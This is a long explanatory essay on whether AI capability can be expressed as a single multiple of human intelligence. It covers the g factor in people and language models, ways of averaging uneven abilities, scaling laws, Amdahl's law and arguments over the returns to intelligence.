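In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is probably also better than average at rotating shapes in her head. Spearman proposed that one general ability, which he called g, explained this pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

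To extract g, a researcher gives many tests to many people and converts every score into a distance from the average on that test. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. (Factor analysis, a close relative, first sets aside whatever each test shares with no other test.) If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the component's share of the variance is

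(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k.

When every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.45, the first principal component accounts for 50.5 per cent of the variance in standardised scores, compared with 10 per cent when the tests are uncorrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share for people at 40 to 60 per cent.

One number therefore summarises people fairly well. It helps predict their education, job performance and health, and independently designed test batteries produce nearly the same g. But it leaves out about half of the differences in people's test scores. If g explains half the variance on every test, someone whose g is higher than 84 per cent of people's will still score below average on about one test in six.

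The correlations also don't show what causes them. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that scores will correlate if every test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them, even if no single ability is used in all of them. Another theory is that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a maths book. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single thing in the mind that produces the pattern. The evidence for the pattern is very strong, but researchers still disagree about whether psychological g exists.

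Correlations also don't depend on the level of scores, which is a bigger problem for defining superintelligence as a multiple. If everyone's score on every test were ten times as high, the correlations would not change, and g would explain the same share of the variance. The average person's g is set to zero by convention, so multiplying it by 10,000 still gives zero.

A pattern found in people does not have to hold for machines. People who can repeat long strings of digits tend to reason well, but a memory card can store billions of digits and cannot reason.

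### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension (33 per cent of the variance), predicting the next word of a text (31 per cent) and reasoning (17 per cent). Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor, which explained 65.6 per cent of the variance.

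The two results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate, and comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so there may be a weaker general factor behind all three. Their statistical model also fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few AI models. Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample but less varied tests. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a single battery of multiple-choice questions, and none tested spatial ability. They had planned to fit a model with four separate abilities taken from human psychology, but it failed.

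Later studies have usually found one large factor but differ on whether there are others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second of borderline significance in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variance and that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues that used three components because three gave the best predictions.

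| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, partly because using fewer tests raises the share. With Krakauer's five benchmarks, the largest component would explain at least 20 per cent even if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

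A bigger worry is that the factor reflects how much computing and data went into each model. Among pupils aged five to eighteen, vocabulary, arithmetic skill and shoe size would all correlate, because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models are usually larger and have had more training, so almost any test would rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that release dates and training compute affect it.

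Krakauer checked for this by subtracting the trend over time from every benchmark. The largest component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so release date accounts for part of the factor but not most of it. But models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, and his adjustment does not remove that difference.

In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters in a model correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score. If size affects the tests only through the general factor, comparing models of equal size would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. That suggests size is not the main cause of the correlation between tests, but two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that a factor can easily measure scale by accident. It adds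 that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, which would make the sample unrepresentative.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the factor, which would produce about the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them.

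Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. These models were good at using computers to carry out long tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's priorities. Burnell and colleagues' data also give some evidence for it. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but to predict text worse (−0.50). A single underlying ability would not explain these opposite correlations.

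Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Its share was 92 per cent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four later ones. He calls the results provisional, and four models are far too few to establish a trend. The share could also fall without specialisation, because correlations shrink when models are closer in ability or when most score near the top of a benchmark.

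Krakauer also reports that once g is removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative. Much of this is a mathematical effect of removing g. When the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, so there seem to be narrower abilities beneath the general one.

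Even a very strong general factor would not let us say that one system is several times as intelligent as another. Krakauer puts the models in his sample on a scale from 0 to 100, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 14 and GPT-4 scores 58. This does not make GPT-4 four times as intelligent, because zero is the score of the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat.

### The case against a single line

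In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, says there is no scientific evidence for any ranking by intelligence of animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is worse than humans at most other things. Kelly thinks of intelligence as many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

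Kelly wrote in his essay that he could find no evidence of AI performance growing exponentially. METR's time horizon has since provided some, at least for software tasks, but this does not affect his point about dimensions.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Turning this into one number would require listing every type of mental task, deciding how much each one matters, measuring a system on all of them and combining the results. They imagine a "Model X" that does this and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

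A single score for intelligence depends heavily on which abilities it counts, as vision shows. Identifying and locating the objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, and it was difficult for computers for decades. If vision counts as intelligence, it deserves a large weight and a chess program that can't see scores badly, but leaving vision out ignores a large part of what human brains do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to choose between these options.

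The weights matter less when abilities are more strongly correlated. If all abilities rose and fell together, Model X and Model Y would give nearly the same results, whatever weights they used. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50. A single number is therefore more defensible than they suggest for comparisons between people or between AI models.

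Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is stronger when it compares a person with a machine. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make. Their example is image classifiers, which can identify objects under a huge range of conditions but change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to see. They conclude that a system can make an absurd mistake and still have general intelligence. They also argue that a high IQ score does not prove that a system has general intelligence, because the link between IQ tests and wider ability comes from studying people.

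One argument for a single number is that arbitrary weights are sometimes useful. Statisticians combine the prices of bread, rent and haircuts into one index, weighting each by how much households spend on it. Somebody could likewise weight mental abilities by what employers pay for them, but the result would be a reasonable measure of economic value and a poor one of intelligence. If machines made translation almost free, its weight would fall, and a machine that was brilliant at translation would score lower even though its abilities hadn't changed.

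Human ability is also an odd unit for measuring other intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a computer. They argue that people are specialists in tasks that helped their ancestors survive. A machine's multiple of human ability is therefore huge at chess or arithmetic partly because humans are weak at them, and small at walking across a crowded room because evolution made humans very good at it.

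Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have objected that brains are extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no human has unlimited time or memory. Their argument is better for defining multiples, because a multiple compares what a machine does with what people actually do, and assuming unlimited time would raise the human score in nearly every comparison.

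### Uneven abilities in AI models

Researchers often describe AI as having a jagged profile, meaning it is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten AI models, most released in 2025, three tests that psychologists use on people. The best models matched or exceeded people on the text versions of all three tests, but they did much worse when the same kinds of problem came as images.

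In one of the tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. People had no record of their earlier moves, and their main difficulty was remembering. They scored 0.96 out of 1 on an easy version with images and 0.88 on a hard one. The models had a full record, but GPT-5 scored only 0.63 from images alone. It scored 0.99 when it also received a text description of the boxes, although the text contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version, and its results varied widely between identical runs.

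Only 11 people took this test, so the human averages are rough, and newer models may handle images better. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor across 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. The two findings are compatible because a general factor describes how models differ from one another. If every model is equally bad at images, that weakness doesn't lower the correlations between tests. The weakness appears only when people take the same tests, which is also when Epoch's single index had problems.

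Particular weaknesses can disappear quickly. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* complains that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. OpenAI released o3 the next day, and a commenter tried it on the same task and it succeeded. The post's author replied that the surprise was the sharp divide between what models can and cannot do, and that one new model doesn't remove it.

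In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues try to show both the profile of an AI's abilities and a total score. They define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divide this standard into ten domains based on a widely used theory of human abilities. Each domain is worth ten points, so an AI that fully matches such an adult scores 100.

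| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for each domain are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, so an employer would have had to explain the same job to it every day. A system with five or six points in every domain could also total 57, but its abilities would be very different. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that even a system with 90 points would be badly impaired if it had none for storing memories.

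Weighting the ten domains equally is also a choice. Three of the ten cover memory, counting working memory, and one covers mathematics. If the three memory domains counted as one, scored at their average, GPT-5 would score about 52 out of 80, or 65 per cent.

The highest possible total represents an educated adult, so the score can show how far a machine falls short of AGI but not how far a superintelligence exceeds it. A machine that solves in a minute what takes a mathematician a year would still get ten points for mathematics, the same as GPT-5.

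### Averaging 100 and one half

Suppose that a machine is 100 times as good as a person at one ability and half as good at another. Suppose also that both abilities have ratio scales, so that the multiples are meaningful. Somebody who wants a single multiple still has to combine the two. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

(100 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 50.25.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes the square root, is

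√(100 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1.

If the machine is only as good as its weakest ability, its overall score is the minimum, 0.5. The same machine can therefore be rated 50 times, seven times, or half as intelligent as a person, depending on how its abilities are combined.

The result also depends on how psychologists count the abilities. If they divide the machine's strong ability into three, the machine is at 100 times the human level on three abilities out of four. If they divide its weak ability into three instead, the machine is at 100 times the human level on only one of the four.

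| Method | Two abilities | Strong ability divided into three | Weak ability divided into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Geometric mean | 7.1 | 27 | 1.9 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The machine is the same in each column. A company that wanted a large multiple could use the arithmetic mean and list its product's strengths in more detail than its weaknesses.

The arithmetic mean can also give contradictory results when the baseline changes. Measured against the person, the machine is 50 times as intelligent. But measured against the machine, the person has a hundredth of the strong ability and twice the weak one, which average 1.005, so the person is slightly more intelligent than the machine. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it makes the machine about seven times as intelligent as the person whichever is the baseline. However, it is zero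 whenever a single ability is zero, so GPT-5, which scored zero for storing memories, would have had zero general intelligence.

Sometimes the job determines which method to use. If a business sells translations and drawings separately, and they are equally valuable, it can reasonably use the arithmetic mean of the machine's output. If every product needs both a translation and a drawing, and each step has a fixed daily capacity, the slower step limits output, so the minimum is correct. A claim about general intelligence doesn't specify a job, so it gives no reason to prefer one method.

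### Better at everything

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No". They grant that extra hardware may not always make an AI smarter and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that a large gap could still open between AI and humans. Animal intelligence is not one quantity either, yet humans are so far ahead of chimpanzees that people have been to the moon.

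This is a good reply to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Athletic ability has more than one dimension, but if Ann runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than Ben, she is the better athlete at those events. Similarly, a machine that beats the best human at every mental ability is superhuman, and we don't need to add up its scores to know that. Each ability needs only an ordinal scale, because only who is ahead matters.

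If a machine is 3 times as good as a person at one ability and 1.2 times as good at another, the arithmetic mean is 2.1, the geometric mean is 1.9 and the minimum is 1.2. All three are above 1, so the machine is ahead by every measure, but how far ahead depends on which one is used. Whatever weights are chosen, these methods give a result between 1.2 and 3.

A claim of "10,000 times" would hold under every choice of weights only if the machine were at least 10,000 times as good as a person at every ability on the list. Any average would then also be at least 10,000. This condition is much stronger than Son's June 2026 forecast that AI would be ahead of people in only 70 to 80 per cent of fields.

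Kelly doubts that any machine will be better at everything. He argues that engineers face trade-offs, and that a tool that does many jobs does each one worse than a specialised tool. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point about limited energy. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every problem.

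These arguments support a narrower conclusion than Kelly's, that a specialised system will often beat a general one with equal resources. But a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain, so a general system could be worse than every specialised machine and still better than every human. It could also contain specialised parts. A commenter under the post about intelligence graphs said that ChatGPT could not reliably predict what code would do, but could get the answer once it had a program to run it. The theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas people care about a small and fairly orderly selection.

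The chimpanzee comparison raises a harder problem, because humans are not better than chimpanzees at everything. Another commenter suggested that a chimpanzee would beat any human at choosing a safe route through the treetops, which is partly a mental task. If superiority required being better at every ability, humans would not count as more intelligent than chimpanzees, or even squirrels. Most definitions of superintelligence therefore allow exceptions, as Bostrom's does with the phrase "virtually all" domains. Somebody then has to decide which exceptions are minor. Being worse than humans at long-term planning would count against a machine much more than being worse at remembering where acorns are buried. This judgement again requires weighting abilities, though much more roughly than a multiple does.

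## Working out what a multiple of computation buys

Computing power is the easiest quantity to multiply, but people who fear or hope for superintelligence care about what a machine could do and what would change as a result. Estimating that from "10,000 times the computation" takes two conversions, from computation to capability and from capability to effects in the world. Each conversion can make the multiple much smaller or much larger.

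### From computation to better predictions

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers track its progress with the loss, which measures how badly it predicts. To calculate the loss, they take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, drop the minus sign and average the results. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5 per cent, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

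Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute, the total number of FLOPs used in training, goes up. If the developer picks a suitable model size and has enough data, the loss is proportional to

C^(−0.05),

where C is the training compute. For 10,000 times the compute, this gives

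10,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.63,

so the loss falls by 37 per cent. A model with a loss of 3 would improve to 1.9, and its typical probability for the right token would rise from 5 to 15 per cent. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by only 3.4 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Such rules have predicted well. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and found that the final loss still followed a scaling law. Their formula includes a floor below which the loss never falls.

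A floor matters for large multiples. Nobody can predict every next word, because writers make choices that the earlier text does not determine, so even an ideal model would have some loss. Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual formula:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α),

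where A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated a floor of about 1.7. They used separate terms for model size and data, each with an exponent of about 0.3. If a developer spends 10,000 times the compute on 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data, the part of the loss above the floor drops by 75 per cent. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the two rules compare as follows.

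| Training compute | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 times | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 million times | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The rules give nearly the same result for the first factor of 10,000 and completely different results for the second. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found the same pattern in real models. The two laws had similar slopes up to about 10^22 FLOPs of training compute, the range that held most of the paper's data, and diverged above that. Training GPT-4 probably took about a thousand times that much compute. Projecting a multiple far beyond today's models therefore relies on the part of the curve that researchers know least about.

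Better algorithms can substitute for some of the hardware. Ferbach and colleagues designed a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and the standard procedure needed up to 40 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. Forecasters measure such gains in "effective compute", where a twofold efficiency gain counts as twice the hardware. But a 40 per cent gain in effective compute lowers the loss by less than 2 per cent if the exponent is 0.05.

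The loss also measures only text prediction, which is just part of how companies now use computing power. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, have begun to match or overtake text prediction as the largest use of training compute. A 37 per cent fall in loss does not measure what those stages add.

### Why a small fall in loss can bring new abilities

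The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose a physics problem and its solution take up 1,000 tokens, and the last token is the answer. If a model raises its probability for that token from 1 to 90 per cent, it goes from failing the problem to solving it, but its average loss over the text falls by only 0.0045.

Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. A model that gets each digit of a sum right 80 per cent of the time has about a 1 per cent chance of getting a whole 20-digit answer right. At 99 per cent per digit, the chance is 82 per cent. Somebody who checks only whole answers will see the ability rise suddenly from almost nothing.

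In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described many such sudden improvements and called them emergent abilities. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford showed that many of the jumps disappear if researchers give credit for partly correct answers. Genewein and colleagues accept that at least some of the jumps come from the choice of measure. Those jumps are easier to predict, but they still matter. A bank can't use a sum with only 16 of its 20 digits correct, so the ability to add is useful to the bank only once every digit is right.

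### What computation buys in a board game

The relation between compute and performance is very different in games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The programs learned only by playing against themselves, using DeepMind's AlphaZero method. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the program played perfectly. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games.

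Ten thousand times the compute is four tenfold increases, or 2,000 points, and the Elo formula converts that to odds of

10^(2,000 ÷ 400) = 100,000 to 1.

The same multiple of computation that cuts a language model's loss by 37 per cent multiplies a Hex program's odds of winning by 100,000. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

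A small advantage can decide a contest, as when a slightly faster sprinter wins almost every race. The Hex result is therefore a better guide to how much extra computation would help in contests such as cyberattacks and trading than in weather forecasting. Hex also has a ceiling, because a program that already plays perfectly cannot improve with another 10,000 times the compute.

Neither exchange rate applies to computation used without good methods. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves. If a program examined every possible sequence, 10,000 times the computation would let it look fewer than three moves further ahead, counting each player's move separately, because three more moves would multiply the number of sequences by 35^3, or about 43,000. Chess programs became superhuman by learning which moves to ignore. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about search in general.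 They add that extra computation alone helps little with some families of problems in which the number of possible solutions grows extremely fast.

### Linear or exponential growth

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways these exchange rates could combine. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in capability, and 10,000 times the compute yields four steps. If capability is instead proportional to effective compute, it also grows exponentially, and the same increase in compute yields 10,000 times the capability. They say the truth could be either of these or anything in between.

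The *International AI Safety Report* found that scores on many benchmarks had recently been rising increasingly fast, which suggests that capability has grown faster than linearly over time. But benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so steady improvement will look like acceleration as scores enter the middle of the range.

The dispute is also partly about which scale to use to measure ability. Jones's Hex programs improved linearly in Elo points and exponentially in odds of winning, and both descriptions fit the same games. Collecting more games would not settle which is the "real" growth in ability. The disagreement becomes factual when it is about effects, such as how many diseases researchers cure or how quickly they design better chips.

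### Amdahl's law

Most work consists of several stages, and a machine may speed up only some of them. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl used this fact to argue against relying on large numbers of processors working in parallel. If a machine does a share p of a job s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 90 are spent thinking and 10 are spent waiting for a laboratory test. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would do the thinking in about 32 seconds. The project would still take just over 10 hours, so it would be only about 10 times faster. An infinitely fast machine would save only another 32 seconds.

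| Share of the job that the machine speeds up | Whole job if that share runs 10 times faster | Whole job if that share runs 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 99 times |
| 99.99% | 10 times | 5,000 times |

In the first two rows, the share matters much more than the multiple. For a project that is half laboratory work, a machine 10,000 times faster than a person is only slightly more useful than one 10 times faster.

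Even research on AI has slow parts. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers, however fast they think, would still have to wait for large training runs to finish and for factories to make better chips.

The law assumes that people keep doing the same job in the same way, but they often don't. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that users with more powerful machines usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory where thinking takes almost no time might also plan its experiments so well that it needs one test where it used to need five. That would cut the 10 hours of waiting to 2 and make the project 50 times faster than before. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over how far a clever enough planner could reduce the slow part.

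### From writing code to releasing software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves records at every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how each one's output changed. The tools ranged from autocomplete that finishes a line as the developer types to agents that work alone on a task.

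| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. A seller of these tools could truthfully advertise a multiple of 17, but a customer waiting for finished software would see a multiple of 1.3.

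The two ends of the table may not cover the same tools. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. The results for agents that work alongside a developer avoid this problem. Those agents raised lines of code by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent, so the gain still shrinks at each stage from code to release.

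Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for that effort. If code and review matter equally at some stage, their estimate implies that doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21 per cent, and multiplying the code by 10,000 raises output by 26 per cent. These gains are even smaller than under Amdahl's law, because in the model getting the code sooner doesn't give reviewers more time.

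The number of new apps grew in most of the four app marketplaces the study covered, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be bad, or users may need longer to find them, and the data do not show which. The study also missed software that companies write for themselves. Books show a similar pattern. In a study that Demirer and colleagues cite, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined.

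These figures describe past tools and may soon be out of date. A randomised trial in 2025 found that AI made experienced developers 19 per cent slower. When METR (2026) tried to measure the effect again, so many developers refused to work without AI that it considered the results unreliable. It still thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. The multiples will probably rise, but whether releases ever catch up with lines of code depends on whether AI can also review and test code and decide what to build.

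### The case for modest returns to intelligence

Bottlenecks limit what a fast machine can do, and some writers also argue that greater intelligence itself has diminishing returns. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that people with extraordinary IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things, because what anyone can achieve depends on the knowledge, tools and opportunities around them. He also noted that science already improves itself, since each discovery helps with the next, yet its progress has been roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

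Noahpinion, the newsletter of economics writer Noah Smith, quotes a more recent version of Chollet's view, responding to claims that AI will have an IQ of 10,000. Chollet thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. Efficiency has a maximum, so he compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. If humans are at 50 per cent of the maximum, no machine can be more than twice as intelligent in this sense. He accepts that machines will also have more speed and memory, but thinks people can get much of that benefit from ordinary computers.

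The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that chance decides so much in areas such as politics that trained people already forecast almost as well as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform these people at forecasting elections. If the best possible forecaster would be right 70 per cent of the time and a good human team is right 65 per cent of the time, a superintelligence could be at most 1.08 times as accurate as the team. In chaotic systems, better measurement also adds little. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions 10,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only 13 days.

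Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 essay asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists ask what one more worker would add to a farm. Although experiments take time, data may not exist, and laws and habits change slowly, he expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That speed-up of about ten would transform medicine, but it is a thousandth of Son's number.

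These arguments are convincing for particular tasks, such as predicting a close election, but much weaker for intelligence in general. Nobody knows what percentage of Chollet's maximum humans have reached. His evidence about IQ comes from comparing people, whose brains are all similar in size and structure, so it is weak evidence about a mind well outside that range.

### Humans, chimpanzees and copies

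The main evidence for large returns is that evolution seems to have produced them once already, in humans. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet there are eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, which survive in the wild largely where humans let them. Nobody would have predicted such a gap from the difference in brain size alone.

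Eliezer Yudkowsky builds on this comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argues that the central question is how much further improvement in thinking results from an investment in better thinking. Human ancestors' brains kept growing over millions of years, although brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous. Natural selection would have stopped favoring larger brains if each increase had brought very little benefit. Yudkowsky concludes that returns were not falling steeply on the way from apes to humans, and sees no reason for them to collapse just above the human level.

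Much depends on how far an AI's improvements to itself lead to further improvements. If each one leads to another 0.9 times as large, the total never exceeds ten times the first. If the factor is 1.1, the improvements keep growing until something else stops them. Nobody can estimate this factor from comparisons with chimpanzees precisely enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1.

The comparison also attributes the effects of culture to brains. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and when farming began some 12,000 years ago there were probably a few million people. The population has since grown roughly a thousandfold with no increase in brain size, because of crops, writing, vaccines and everything else that one generation can hand to the next. A somewhat better brain may have mattered mainly because it made that accumulation possible, and a species can cross that threshold only once.

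That objection supports Chollet's emphasis on knowledge and tools, but AI could still have large effects, because machines may accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, whereas each human has to start from nothing and study for twenty years. Noahpinion argues that such advantages could transform the economy even if AI never becomes much more intelligent than a person. For example, no single employee of the German optics company Zeiss knows everything that goes into its mirrors for chip-making machines, but an AI that watched all of them at once might learn it.

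Copying AI researchers can also offset the tendency of research to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Training that many people takes decades, but a company could start 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by diverting computing power from other work. But 10,000 times as many researchers would cover only about three more increases of that size, since 18^3 is 5,832.

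### One transition or many

I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion suggests that the world changes once, soon after machines can improve themselves. The essay *When Machines Improve Machines* objects that machines already improve themselves. Intel's engineers design each generation of chips on computers that run on the previous one, and this has produced steady growth and no explosion. Noahpinion similarly observes that in 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems while most people's daily lives went on much as before.

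Amdahl's law makes both observations weaker evidence than they seem. If machines work 10,000 times faster than people, a job in which they do half the work runs twice as fast. Raising their share to 90 per cent makes it 10 times as fast, 99 per cent makes it 99 times as fast, and 100 per cent makes it 10,000 times as fast. Nearly all the gain comes from the last 1 per cent, so a job can look almost unaffected until shortly before it changes completely. The law applies to Intel because human engineers still did part of the work there.

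Some models of AI research show the same late acceleration. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how governments could verify limits on AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and that better AI also speeds it up. Its capability index takes 15 months to reach the halfway point and about 3 months to cover the second half. These assumptions are not measurements, but the result shows that diminishing returns to computation don't rule out acceleration.

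Humans will stop being the bottleneck at different times in different kinds of work. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, while a drug company has to wait to see whether patients get better. Genewein and colleagues therefore doubt that human-level AI would cause a single step change, and think a series of transformations across science and technology may be more likely. That seems the better guess for society as a whole, although people in any one field might experience its transformation as sudden.

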